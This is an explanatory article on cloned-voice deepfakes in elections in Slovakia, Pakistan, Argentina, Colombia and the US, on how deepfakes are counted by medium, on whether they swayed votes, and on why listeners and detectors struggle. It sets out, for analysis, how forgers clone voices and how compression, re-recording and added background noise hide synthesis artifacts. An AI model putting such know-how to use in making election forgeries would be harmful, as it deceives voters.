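# Cloned voices in elections and the difficulty of verifying audio

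## What happened when cloned voices appeared in elections?

A voice clone is a software model that reproduces a particular person's voice, or the speech the model produces. Companies sell the software for advertisements, pranks and novelty gifts. Since 2023 people have also used it in election campaigns to make audio deepfakes of politicians, which are recordings of a cloned voice saying things the real person never said.

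DW's *Audio deepfakes* describes two ways to clone a voice. In text-to-speech, the maker gives the software reference recordings of the target and types the words, and the software generates speech in the target's voice. In voice conversion, someone speaks the words aloud, and the software keeps what they said but replaces their timbre and melody with the target's.

In 2024, cloning a voice required one minute of sample speech and a subscription of five dollars a month, according to Hany Farid, who studies media forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. His estimate appears in *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for reporters from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The man who made a fake Joe Biden robocall for the New Hampshire primary that year said it cost him a dollar and took less than twenty minutes.

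Many of these "audio" fakes are video files. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are built around pictures, so people who want to spread a recording there usually combine it with a photograph and add subtitles, which also help when the sound is poor. Such a clip is still an audio deepfake, since only the sound is presented as evidence. When someone puts cloned speech over moving footage of the speaker, the result is a cloned soundtrack, and people who count deepfakes disagree about whether to list it as audio, video or both.

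### Slovakia, September 2023

Cloned voices circulated before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election* begins its timeline with a recording published a week before the vote by Kulturblog, an extremist outlet with financial and staff ties to the far-right party Republika. In the recording, Zuzana Čaputová, then the president, seemed to endorse a Republika candidate, Milan Mazurek. A text note on Telegram disclosed the use of AI, but the recording itself reportedly did not make this clear.

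Two days later Republika released two videos attacking LGBTQ+ people that used the cloned voices of Čaputová and of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia. The videos carried a disclaimer that the voices were fictitious, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reportedly left them up as satire. The disclaimer appeared 15 seconds into a 20-second video, according to WIRED's *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023). Richard Kuchta, an analyst at the research group Reset, thought the placement was an attempt to trick listeners.

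On 26 September, a clip appeared with no disclaimer, in which Šimečka's voice promised a steep rise in the price of beer. Meta alerted Demagog, a Slovak organisation it contracts to check facts, which had never handled a suspected voice clone before. Demagog's staff traced the clip to an anonymous Instagram account, phoned experts and tried a detector (software that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic) from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. After a few hours, they were ready to say they believed someone had altered the recording. Facebook then labelled the audio with a warning that "the photo or image" had been edited.

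The recording that made the Slovak case widely known appeared two days later. In it, Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seem to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. It lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds and plays over a still image of the two, with subtitles. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how it spread. The file's metadata give a creation time shortly after ten in the morning on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest source the article found. Harabin had forwarded material from that account 27 times before. He later said he did not remember sharing anything of the kind.

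The clip drew about 13,000 views on Harabin's Telegram channel. It spread further on Facebook after Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two personal accounts at around three in the afternoon. His posts drew some 50,000 views. Robert Barca, who checks Slovak Facebook posts for the news agency AFP, put the total above 100,000, with another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. The clip also circulated in chain emails with a transcript attached. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) quotes a post in which Marček wrote that Progressive Slovakia was finished "if this recording is real, and I have no doubt of that."

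This happened during Slovakia's election silence, the 48 hours before a vote when the law bans campaigning and the publication of polls. The Dial reports that neither the media nor the government could make specific statements about the clip. Officials could say only that it concerned a party chairman, and the police warned people on Facebook to beware of AI-made videos and recordings without identifying any. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) calls the rule a remnant of the age of legacy media, and it did not restrain private Facebook accounts.

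Šimečka still denounced the clip on X as a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense", in the translation carried by ANSA (2023), and Denník N's editor-in-chief wrote that it was a deepfake. AFP's fact-checkers started work at 3:45 p.m. and published shortly before ten that night, more than a day before the polls opened. But the rule limited the correction. A voter who heard the clip on Thursday afternoon could easily have voted on Saturday without encountering a plain statement from any public authority that it was false.

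AFP found several anomalies in the clip and wrote that "the voices contained in it are not natural", but added that no tool could identify AI-made content with certainty. Barca had asked outside experts and marked the passages where the intonation and melody of the speech went wrong. The Interior Ministry's centre for hybrid threats also judged the clip synthetic, partly because of the speakers' unnatural tempo, and the state media regulator separately concluded that it was a forgery. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech investigative outlet investigace.cz, agreed that it was not authentic but thought it impossible to say how it was made. These conclusions rest on experts listening to the clip and on denials from both supposed speakers. No one has produced the source file or identified the maker. The evidence of forgery is good, and nobody has offered any that the clip is authentic,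 but there is no laboratory proof.

Meta's rules were another obstacle. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, explained in a February 2024 decision on an altered Biden video that the company's manipulated-media policy covered only AI-made videos showing people saying words they had not said. The Slovak file was technically a video, but only its sound was fake, and WIRED reported that the policy did not cover it. That left fact-checking, under which Meta labels a post and shows it to fewer people. About three hours after the clip surfaced, the state media regulator asked the platforms to block or label it. TikTok acted first, and Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening, but Marček's copy was still up, with its label, in November.

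The Board urged Meta to bring audio under the policy, and later in 2024 Meta agreed. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the company would start labelling audio as "made with AI" when it detected indicators of AI in the file or when the uploader disclosed its use. An uploader like whoever ran "Gabika Ha" would presumably neither leave such indicators nor disclose the use of AI.

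Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, though De Nadal and Jančárik think it is too simple to attribute the loss to the clip. Tódová filed a criminal complaint.

### Pakistan, February 2024

Pakistan voted on 8 February 2024 with the former prime minister Imran Khan in jail. Candidates of his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), stood as independents after the party lost its ballot symbol. In fake clips that circulated on the day before the vote and on election day, Khan and other PTI figures all appeared to announce that they were boycotting the election, which gave supporters who believed the clips a reason to stay at home.

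The Khan clip was audio only, posted on X on 7 February. PTI called it fake the same day. Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024) reports that two sets of analysts, working separately, concluded with high confidence that software had made the voice. One was an audio forensics specialist, who heard flat intonation and background noise apparently added afterwards. The other was a team at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, which ran four detection models. Other checks were less conclusive. Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, ran part of the clip through a commercial detector and got a 59 percent chance of AI, which is weak evidence. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking outlet, said it could not investigate the recording independently and called it only "likely AI-generated". One post of the clip had 172,200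 views by then.

The other clips were videos, and the fact-checkers dealt with most of them by finding the footage that the makers had started from.

Muhammad Basharat Raja, a candidate for the National Assembly, had posted a three-minute statement on 1 February complaining that the authorities were harassing his party. Soch Fact Check found that the version circulating on 7 February matched it until 2:28, when the voice changes and announces a boycott on Khan's instructions. Replacing only the ending was clever, because everything before it was Raja's real complaint.

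Somebody replaced the whole soundtrack of a video of Sher Afzal Marwat, PTI's senior vice-president. The footage came from 29 January, when he had asked people to vote for the PTI-backed candidate sitting beside him. Soch Fact Check found the original on a television station's YouTube channel after checking several statements he had recorded that day in the same clothes. Goel (2024) found the same footage independently through a reverse image search and confirmed the match by comparing the moment at which Marwat looks down. The accounts that posted the fake included a Facebook profile called "Fact Check", which shared it on the day of the vote, and one copy on X passed 477,700 views. Some captions claimed that five major candidates had already pulled out, which made the fake clips seem to corroborate one another.

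The fake of Naeem Haider Panjutha, one of Khan's lawyers, used a late-December video about his rejected nomination papers. It was posted by an X account with two followers and a handle one letter shorter than his real one, and it got fewer than 200 views. Soch Fact Check noted that the sound was completely out of sync with his lips. A fifth clip, 25 seconds long, showed Yasmin Rashid, a former provincial health minister then in police custody, and drew more than 143,000 views on X. Nobody traced an original for this clip, but Soch Fact Check pointed to pixelation around the mouth and a voice that did not resemble hers in an interview from a year earlier.

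These fact-checks establish that none of the politicians made the announcement, but they are less conclusive about whether AI was used. Finding the original footage proves that somebody replaced the sound, though a human mimic could have recorded the replacement. Soch Fact Check allowed for this in Panjutha's case, concluding that the clip "is doctored or could be a deepfake". It called Marwat's clip "likely" the work of AI and, on similar evidence, called Raja's a deepfake without qualification. Only the Khan recording, which had no original footage to find, underwent forensic voice analysis.

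Whoever made the Khan fake also had an example to copy, because PTI had openly cloned Khan's voice, with his participation, in December 2023. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) reports that he sent out a shorthand script, lawyers expanded it, and the party ran the text through a cloning tool. The speech closed a five-hour online rally that drew more than 4.5 million views, and it was labelled as an AI voice based on his notes. PTI could not hold public rallies, and the state had banned Khan from radio and television, so voters had almost no other way to hear him say anything new. His account kept releasing AI voice messages during the campaign. Sloan's *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (2024) describes a victory speech in his cloned voice after the vote.

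The approved speech and the fake differed in consent and labelling, neither of which is audible. In English translation, both open with the same greeting to "my fellow Pakistanis" and go on to describe a crackdown on the party. By February, PTI supporters had good reason to expect messages from prison in a slightly artificial version of Khan's voice. Because the approved messages also sounded odd, an odd voice was less useful for spotting the fake than it might have been in another country.

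### Argentina, 2023 and 2025

Argentina's best-known case may not involve a cloned voice. In the second week of October 2023, before the presidential vote on the 22nd, recordings began to circulate that seemed to be of Carlos Melconian, the economist whom the opposition candidate Patricia Bullrich had chosen as her economy minister. Bullrich told a radio station that the material had been made with "voices and artificial intelligence", but offered no proof. The Buenos Aires Times could not confirm whether the recordings were genuine and unaltered. Sergio Massa, the government's candidate, also dismissed them as rubbish, which counts somewhat against Bullrich's theory that the government's side was behind them.

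A few days later the two appeared on television with the veteran host Mirtha Legrand, who asked Melconian whether the recordings were true or false and whether he had talked to anyone like that. El Trece (2023), the channel's own site, reported that the pair had denied the recordings, but the answers it quotes from Melconian contain no denial. He said he had no regular lawyer, he was 66 and had gone into politics only twice, and then came the jolt. Legrand urged him to defend himself, and Bullrich stepped in. By now she was saying "we don't know how it was made" rather than that AI had made it.

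The liar's dividend is the benefit that a public figure gets by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. De Nadal and Jančárik take the term from a 2019 essay by Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, and explain that it depends on public scepticism, which liars can exploit. The excuse becomes more plausible as more people learn about voice cloning. It is easy to make, and journalists must then show that the recording is real. GIJN reports that politicians in India and Ethiopia have already tried it.

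Nobody established whether the recordings were genuine, so it is unclear whether Bullrich and Melconian benefited from such a dividend. If the recordings were fake, Bullrich was right, even if only by luck. The episode does show how little the defence requires, since Melconian got through a direct question on national television without saying whether the voice was his.

Some days after Argentina's legislative elections of 26 October 2025, a recording circulated in which Axel Kicillof, governor of Buenos Aires Province, seemed to blame the former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner for their coalition's defeat. He sounded as if he were on the phone to a radio programme. *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025), a review by the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, identifies the recording as AI-made. It came too late to affect the vote,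 though it may have affected relations inside the coalition.

Chequeado also documented videos with cloned voices from the campaign itself. In one, new audio over a 2015 campaign spot made former president Mauricio Macri appear to back a rival party. In another, Kicillof seemed to confess that he had failed on crime, drug trafficking, health and schools. That video began as a joke on a TikTok account that labelled it as AI, but other users shared it without the label.

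### Colombia, 2023

Before Colombia's local elections of 29 October 2023, recordings circulated on social media that supposedly came from Alejandro Eder and Carlos Fernando Galán, candidates for mayor of Cali and Bogotá. The fact-checking site Colombiacheck reported a suspicion that AI had created them, which is weaker evidence than AFP and Logically Facts offered on the Slovak and Pakistani recordings. It was not established whether the voices were the candidates' own or, if they were not, whether AI had produced them.

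### The clips compared

In the table, "shown synthetic" means that the maker disclosed using AI, or that specialists or fact-checkers concluded that AI had made the voice. "Suspected" includes clips that are certainly false but for which the evidence of AI use is weaker.

| Clip | Date | Form | Days before the vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Čaputová endorses Mazurek (Slovakia) | About 23 September 2023 | Audio deepfake | 7 | Shown synthetic (disclosed on Telegram) |
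| Republika's two videos with Čaputová's and Šimečka's voices | About 25 September 2023 | Videos with cloned voices | 5 | Shown synthetic (disclaimer in the videos) |
| Šimečka on beer prices | 26 September 2023 | Audio deepfake posted as video | 4 | Suspected; fact-checkers judged it altered |
| Šimečka and Tódová on vote-rigging | 28 September 2023 | Audio under a still image, with subtitles | 2 | Shown synthetic, by expert listening |
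| Melconian (Argentina) | Week of 9 October 2023 | Sound recordings | About 12 | Disputed |
| Eder and Galán (Colombia) | Before 29 October 2023 | Recordings | Not established | Suspected |
| Khan announces a boycott (Pakistan) | 7 February 2024 | Sound recording | 1 | Shown synthetic |
| Raja announces a boycott | 7 February 2024 | New ending on real footage | 1 | Suspected; false sound proved |
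| Panjutha announces a boycott | 7 February 2024 | New sound on real footage | 1 | Suspected; false sound proved |
| Rashid announces a boycott | 7 February 2024 | Video with altered mouth and voice | 1 | Suspected; announcement false |
| Marwat announces a boycott | 8 February 2024 | New sound on real footage | 0 | Suspected; false sound proved |
| Kicillof blames Fernández de Kirchner (Argentina) | Days after 26 October 2025 | Audio posing as a radio phone call | After the vote | Shown synthetic |

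## Are cloned voices used more than fake videos, and do they work better?

People who call cloned voices the main deepfake threat to elections usually claim both that deceivers use them more than fake video and that they do more damage. Counts of known clips are relevant only to the first claim, and the results depend largely on how the counter classifies a video with a cloned soundtrack.

### Counts by medium

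The best statistical evidence that cloned voices are used more than fake videos comes from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank that tracks election deepfakes from 1 September 2023 onwards. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 133 cases in 30 countries after about a year. AI audio appears in 69 percent, AI video in 55 percent and AI images in 20 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 44 percent of the cases combine media, mostly audio with video.

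If every combination includes audio, 25 percent of the cases (69 minus 44), or about 33 of the 133, are audio alone. If every combination also includes video, another 11 percent are video alone and 20 percent are images alone. On these assumptions, much of the 69 percent consists of videos with a cloned soundtrack, and cases with AI video outnumber audio-only cases by about two to one, although AI sound appears in more cases overall than AI video does. The 25 percent is a minimum, because any combination of video and images without audio would raise it.

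The method in GMF's *Spitting Images* also affects the result. Staff include a case only if it drew international media coverage or a fact-check, and they work mostly from English-language news. They count similar fakes from one campaign as one case. They keep contested recordings, with a note, and delete only those proved authentic, so some of the 133 may be genuine. The method has a "mixed" category but no rule for real footage with new sound, such as the Marwat clip from Pakistan.

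A dataset from Northwestern University and Bar-Ilan University suggests the opposite. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025) collected 231 deepfakes about the 2024 US presidential election: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. Audio made up about 10 percent of the total, and standalone audio may have made up less. The team counted a video with sound as both video and audio, so some of the 24 clips may be soundtracks of the 38 videos.

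The team started with 414 items from an academic database, fact-checkers and news alerts for the word "deepfake". They dropped 59 that were no longer online, 16 from websites instead of social media, two from platforms with too few entries, and 106 from outside May to December 2024. This procedure leaves out phone calls and private messages, two of the channels best suited to sound. It also leaves out the fake Biden robocall, which went out in January. Of the 231 remaining items, 149 date from six days in mid-August, so the split by medium depends heavily on what people were posting that week.

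The two counts also use different units. Postiglione and colleagues would count a hundred joke pictures of a candidate as a hundred items, while GMF would count them once, as a campaign, or not at all if no journalist wrote about them. Both units are valid, but counting individual items gives more weight to whatever is quickest to make and post in bulk.

Other large surveys are less helpful on this question. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, collected 215 incidents of generative AI use from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) classifies 90 percent of them as "content creation", which combines audio messages, images, videos and social media posts. Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*,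 gathered 402 items in four countries from the feeds of dummy accounts, but they were looking for visual material, so their sample excluded audio-only files.

Among deepfake incidents of all kinds, not just those in elections, fake video is well ahead of voice cloning. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* gives a vendor's breakdown of 45.6 percent video, 25.2 percent mixed media, 17.4 percent images and 10.5 percent voice cloning. The data run from January 2020 to March 2026, according to IT Brief UK, and political manipulation accounts for about a quarter of the cases. Even if every mixed-media case included a cloned voice, cloned voices would appear in only 36 percent of incidents, roughly half of GMF's share.

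| Count | What it covers | Audio | Video | Images | Treatment of combined media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | 133 election cases in 30 countries, from September 2023 | 69% | 55% | 20% | Counted under each medium |
| Postiglione and colleagues | 231 social media items, US election, May to December 2024 | 10% | 16% | 73% | Video with sound counted twice |
| Biometric Update | Deepfakes of all kinds, January 2020 to March 2026 | 10.5% | 45.6% | 17.4% | Separate category, 25.2% |

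### What reaches the experts

The human rights group WITNESS has drawn attention to fake audio most persistently. It runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts who examine suspect media for journalists and fact-checkers. In its 2023 pilot, the network looked at dozens of clips and chose to investigate six in depth, all high-impact cases involving elections or human rights. Four of the six were audio. Shirin Anlen, who managed the project, told GIJN that the proportion surprised the researchers.

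Six cases is a small sample, and they were selected in two ways. Anlen said the network works mainly with fact-checkers and local journalists who have limited access to detection tools, and they have little reason to send in a clip they can verify themselves. Soch Fact Check could expose the Raja and Marwat videos by finding the original footage. A supposed leak of a private phone call has no original footage to find, so it is more likely to end up with WITNESS. The network then selected cases for their impact. Its figure is therefore decent evidence that audio is common among the consequential cases that journalists find hard to verify, but only weak evidence of what deceivers make most often.

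WITNESS still held this view two years later. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) called audio "the most prevalent and yet the most challenging type of AI manipulation", but gave no numbers. They also described a sharp rise in suspected AI videos during 2025, especially after Google and OpenAI released the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2. One of their examples, a fake news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador, was among the most convincing AI news videos the network had seen.

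This surge weakens the claim about audio because making a convincing video is no longer so much harder than cloning a voice. It also makes the claim harder to test, because Veo 3 and Sora 2 generate speech along with the picture. In a count like GMF's, every talking video from these models would count as both audio and video, so the share of cases "with AI audio" could rise even if nobody made another sound-only fake.

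### Counts from the 2026 elections

Counts from 2026 show that election deepfakes have become routine, but not whether cloned voices are more common than fake videos. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports a tally by the internet privacy company Surfshark of 235 incidents in 46 countries since 2020. The United States had 34 between January and September 2026, already more than the 28 in all of 2024. The tally is broken down by channel but not by medium. Where the channel was known, social media accounted for 84 percent of incidents and news and broadcast media for 11 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for phone calls, messaging apps and websites together.

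Surfshark builds its tally from news reports, which seldom cover private calls and messages. GMF noted that many of its cases began in WhatsApp groups before anyone posted them publicly. The totals also depend on who collects them. Surfshark has recorded between 52 and 74 incidents a year since 2024, while IPIE, using a broader definition, found 215 in 2024.

In Brazil, which voted on 4 October 2026, the fact-checking agency Lupa found 554 deepfakes among 920 pieces of AI content, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) adds that the count covered 40 days of the campaign. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reports that AI was most often used to fake endorsements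 of candidates, and that some of these clips drew millions of views. Endorsements can be faked in any medium, so the total of 554 doesn't show whether cloned voices were used more than fake videos. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Lupa and the Brazilian institution FAAP, which found at least 40 viral AI videos and images between February and June.

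Before the US midterms of November 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voter data, according to *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). A count of fakes meant to influence voters could easily miss this fraud.

### Why a deceiver might choose audio

The fake Biden robocall shows the appeal of faking audio. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call in which Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Addicting Info's *AI deepfakes and elections* reports that thousands of people received the call. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that a consultant for a rival Democratic campaign had paid him.

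The recording cost him only a dollar, but faking a voice without AI is also inexpensive. *WIRED data*, a table of AI incidents from the 2024 elections, estimates that a fake recording of Barack Obama would have cost 250 dollars without AI, the price of hiring a voice actor for an hour. Any presidential campaign could afford that. Cloning makes more difference to an amateur with no budget, or to someone who wants many voices at short notice.

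Delivery by phone probably mattered more. A robocall goes straight to chosen numbers, and GIJN notes that it suits older people, who vote often. It leaves no public post for a rival or fact-checker to find, and reporters have great trouble tracing the source of such calls. A phone call also gives the forger an excuse for poor sound and the lack of a picture. Olga Yurkova, co-founder of the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake, similarly told GIJN that she thought audio had more potential than video to spread in WhatsApp chats.

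The US Federal Communications Commission responded to the call in February 2024 by banning AI voices in robocalls, and later fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression, in June 2025.

The call's effect on turnout is unknown. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, but his victory does not show how many people, if any, the call kept at home.

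### Did the Slovak clip swing the election?

The most famous claim that a cloned voice affected an election comes from Slovakia. GIJN's guide states as fact that one "helped swing the election" there, and the main support for this is a gap between the exit polls and the result. The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) reports that Fico's party, Smer, was several points behind Progressive Slovakia in the exit polls but beat it by 23 percent to 18 in the official count.

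This gap is poor evidence for the claim, because exit pollsters question people who have just voted. Someone who heard the vote-rigging clip on Thursday and switched to Smer on Saturday would have told the pollster "Smer", so the exit poll would have included the clip's effect. A difference between an exit poll and the count points to a fault in the poll, such as some voters refusing to take part or lying.

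De Nadal and Jančárik prefer the explanation that voters refused to answer the exit poll, as does Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia. Valášek told The Times that many Fico voters expected the election to be rigged, thought the pollsters were part of the conspiracy and would not talk to them. A clip about vote-rigging could have added to that suspicion. If so, it distorted the exit poll, but that would not mean it changed the result.

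Valášek also doubted that the clip had cost his party votes. Its analysis suggested that the party had done better than its rivals among undecided voters in the last days of the campaign. The Times gives no figures from this analysis, and parties are not neutral judges of their own campaigns. Still, the party did not blame the forgery for its loss, although it had an obvious motive to do so.

The size of the margin is another reason for doubt. Slovaks cast about three million votes, so five percentage points is about 150,000 votes. To create that lead from a tie, the clip would have had to move about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or persuade about 150,000 Progressive Slovakia supporters to stay at home. AFP's Robert Barca had counted roughly 130,000 views, including repeat views and views by people who would never have voted for Šimečka. The real audience may have been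 larger, as Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, told The Times that hundreds of thousands had heard the clip. Even with an audience that size, the clip would have had to sway an extraordinary share of its listeners.

The two Šimečka clips could still have had a smaller effect. Veronika Hinčová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog thought they might have prompted his opponents to vote. Progressive Slovakia's success with undecided voters does not rule this out, because people who already disliked the party would not have been undecided.

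De Nadal and Jančárik look for the causes of Fico's victory in conditions that existed long before the clip. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed disinformation about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active for over a decade, and support for Ukraine was falling. These conditions made the forgery easier to believe, but they also gave people reasons to vote for Fico without it. De Nadal and Jančárik still take deepfakes seriously, and warn that researchers cannot see what circulates in encrypted messaging apps.

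### What it would take to measure an effect

To measure a recording's effect on votes, a researcher would need to know who heard it, find similar people who did not, and learn how both groups voted. This is difficult with viral clips. The people who saw the Slovak forgery on Štefan Harabin's Telegram channel followed a pro-Kremlin politician, so comparing their votes with everyone else's would mostly show what they already believed. And because the ballot is secret, the researcher would have to rely on how people said they voted.

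A robocall's effect on turnout is easier to study because the caller has a list of numbers and American states keep records of who voted, though not of whom they voted for. A researcher with the list could compare turnout among people on it with turnout among similar people who got no call. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in turnout from 50 percent to 49, at the conventional five percent significance level, the researcher would need about 39,000 people in each group. If only a few thousand people received the call, a one-point effect would probably go unnoticed, though it could decide a close race.

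Experiments can control who hears a clip, but they usually measure opinions instead of votes. OpenAI tested political audio clips voiced by its GPT-4o model on people in American states with safe Senate races, as part of a study with more than 3,800 participants. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the AI clips shifted opinion 78 percent as much as clips recorded by humans. A week later the measured effect of the AI clips was −0.72 percent, so the initial shift had not lasted. The study tested a synthetic voice making a political case, not a forged confession in a candidate's voice, which might work differently because it gives listeners apparent evidence of wrongdoing.

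*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) recorded about 200 people's views of Biden before and after they watched real and fake video clips. How well they identified the clips did not predict how their views of him changed. The study had no audio-only group, so it cannot show whether cloned voices work better than fake videos.

Barari, Lucas and Munger compared fake video and audio in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, a study first circulated in 2021. They showed Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the video was no more convincing than the audio or the text. This suggests that neither video nor audio has a large advantage when people receive the same story in a survey.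 It leaves open whether audio works better in a campaign, where it can arrive by phone the day before the vote.

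## Why can listeners and analysts not settle the question quickly?

A fact-checker with a suspect video can compare the lips with the words, look for faults in the face frame by frame and work out where the speaker was standing. They can also search for the footage the forger started from, as Soch Fact Check did with the Marwat video in Pakistan. Public events leave plenty of other evidence. During Ghana's 2024 campaign, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. As anlen (2025) pointed out in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, the video's several camera angles, large crowd and sign-language interpreter would have been almost impossible to fake.

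Reverse searches don't help with fabricated calls, according to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*, a 2026 paper on the shortcomings of detection tools. Fact-checkers examining a supposedly leaked phone call therefore often have to rely mainly on detectors.

### What a sound file leaves to check

An analyst who has only a sound file can study the speaker's rhythm, accent and word choice, as well as any background sounds. Software can also show how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, and may reveal abrupt joins where somebody has cut the recording. Ordinary recording and sharing can obscure all of these clues.

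Background noise and music can drown out artifacts, the traces that synthesis or editing leaves in a file. Loud music did this in a clip supposedly of Georgia's president. The experts were more confident in their results for a clip supposedly of Russia's president, in which one person spoke with no background noise. People talking over each other causes similar problems, as in a purported phone call between an Indian politician and an influencer. A detector may also misclassify a recording that mixes real and cloned voices as entirely real or entirely fake.

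Background sound is weak evidence that a recording is genuine, because a forger can add it. An audio editor told the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa that a recording supposedly made in a market is still suspicious if it is too quiet. Kunle Adebajo, head of investigations at the Nigerian outlet HumAngle, said forgers can now add breathing as well.

Messaging apps and social networks compress audio by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which may also remove the artifacts of voice cloning. Playing a recording aloud and capturing it on another device also degrades the evidence, because the new file includes the acoustics of the room and the limits of the second microphone, and its metadata describe only the second recording. Some channels also produce audio unlike a detector's training data. For example, models produced no conclusive result for a supposed walkie-talkie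 conversation from Sudan's civil war because radio speech occupied different frequencies from the audio they were trained on.

### How well people judge by ear

Most voters have no forensic software and must rely on their ears. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants in total. The experiments presented the same speeches in different forms to test how much the picture helps people detect fakes.

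In one experiment, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real. Half were fabricated. Participants knew this and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They were right 57 percent of the time with transcripts, 81 percent with audio, and 85 or 86 percent with video and sound, depending on whether there were subtitles.

A later experiment with 1,006 people was closer to real life. The fakes used text-to-speech voices, and participants got no feedback and did not know how many speeches were fake. Accuracy fell to 65 percent for audio and 74 percent for video with sound. The synthetic voices probably caused some of the drop. When Groh and colleagues voiced fake videos with either an actor or text-to-speech, participants caught 83 percent of those with the actor and 72 percent of those with text-to-speech.

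These participants all knew they were looking for fakes, so Groh and colleagues asked another 200 people only what came to mind after each clip. They voiced suspicion about 32 percent of the fake videos but only 13 percent of the fake audio clips. They also suspected 9 percent of the genuine audio clips, so a cloned voice aroused little more suspicion than a real one. Someone who comes across a clip on Facebook is more like these 200 people than like the participants told to look for fakes.

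Real footage can also make a false voice more believable. In another of the experiments, people heard a voice actor imitating Biden or Trump and had to say whether it was the politician. They recognised the imitation about 85 percent of the time from sound alone, but only about 75 percent when it accompanied real footage of the speech. Cloned soundtracks such as Marwat's may benefit from the same effect, because real footage lacks the visual flaws that can help viewers spot a fake video.

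Biden and Trump have unusually familiar voices, but Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested clones of 220 ordinary Americans. They made the clones with software from ElevenLabs, whose tools also produced the fake Biden robocall. The researchers played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time. The median listener said yes 11 percent of the time when the clips came from two real people with similar voices.

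A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, so they called a third of the real recordings AI. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones, so they might do better with a recording as long as the two-minute Slovak one.

The wider research doesn't show that people are generally worse at judging audio than video. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues (2024), puts average accuracy at 62 percent for audio and 57 percent for video. The audio figure rests on only eight results, and its 95 percent interval runs from 38 to 83 percent, so the apparent advantage for audio may be due to chance. The studies also used different fakes, whereas Groh and colleagues kept the speech the same, which makes their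 design better for measuring what a listener loses when the picture is missing.

The listeners in these experiments often did better than chance, though not well enough to settle a disputed recording. WITNESS (2026) therefore goes too far when it refers to the "general inability of the human ear" to spot fakes. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgements.

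### How experts examine a recording

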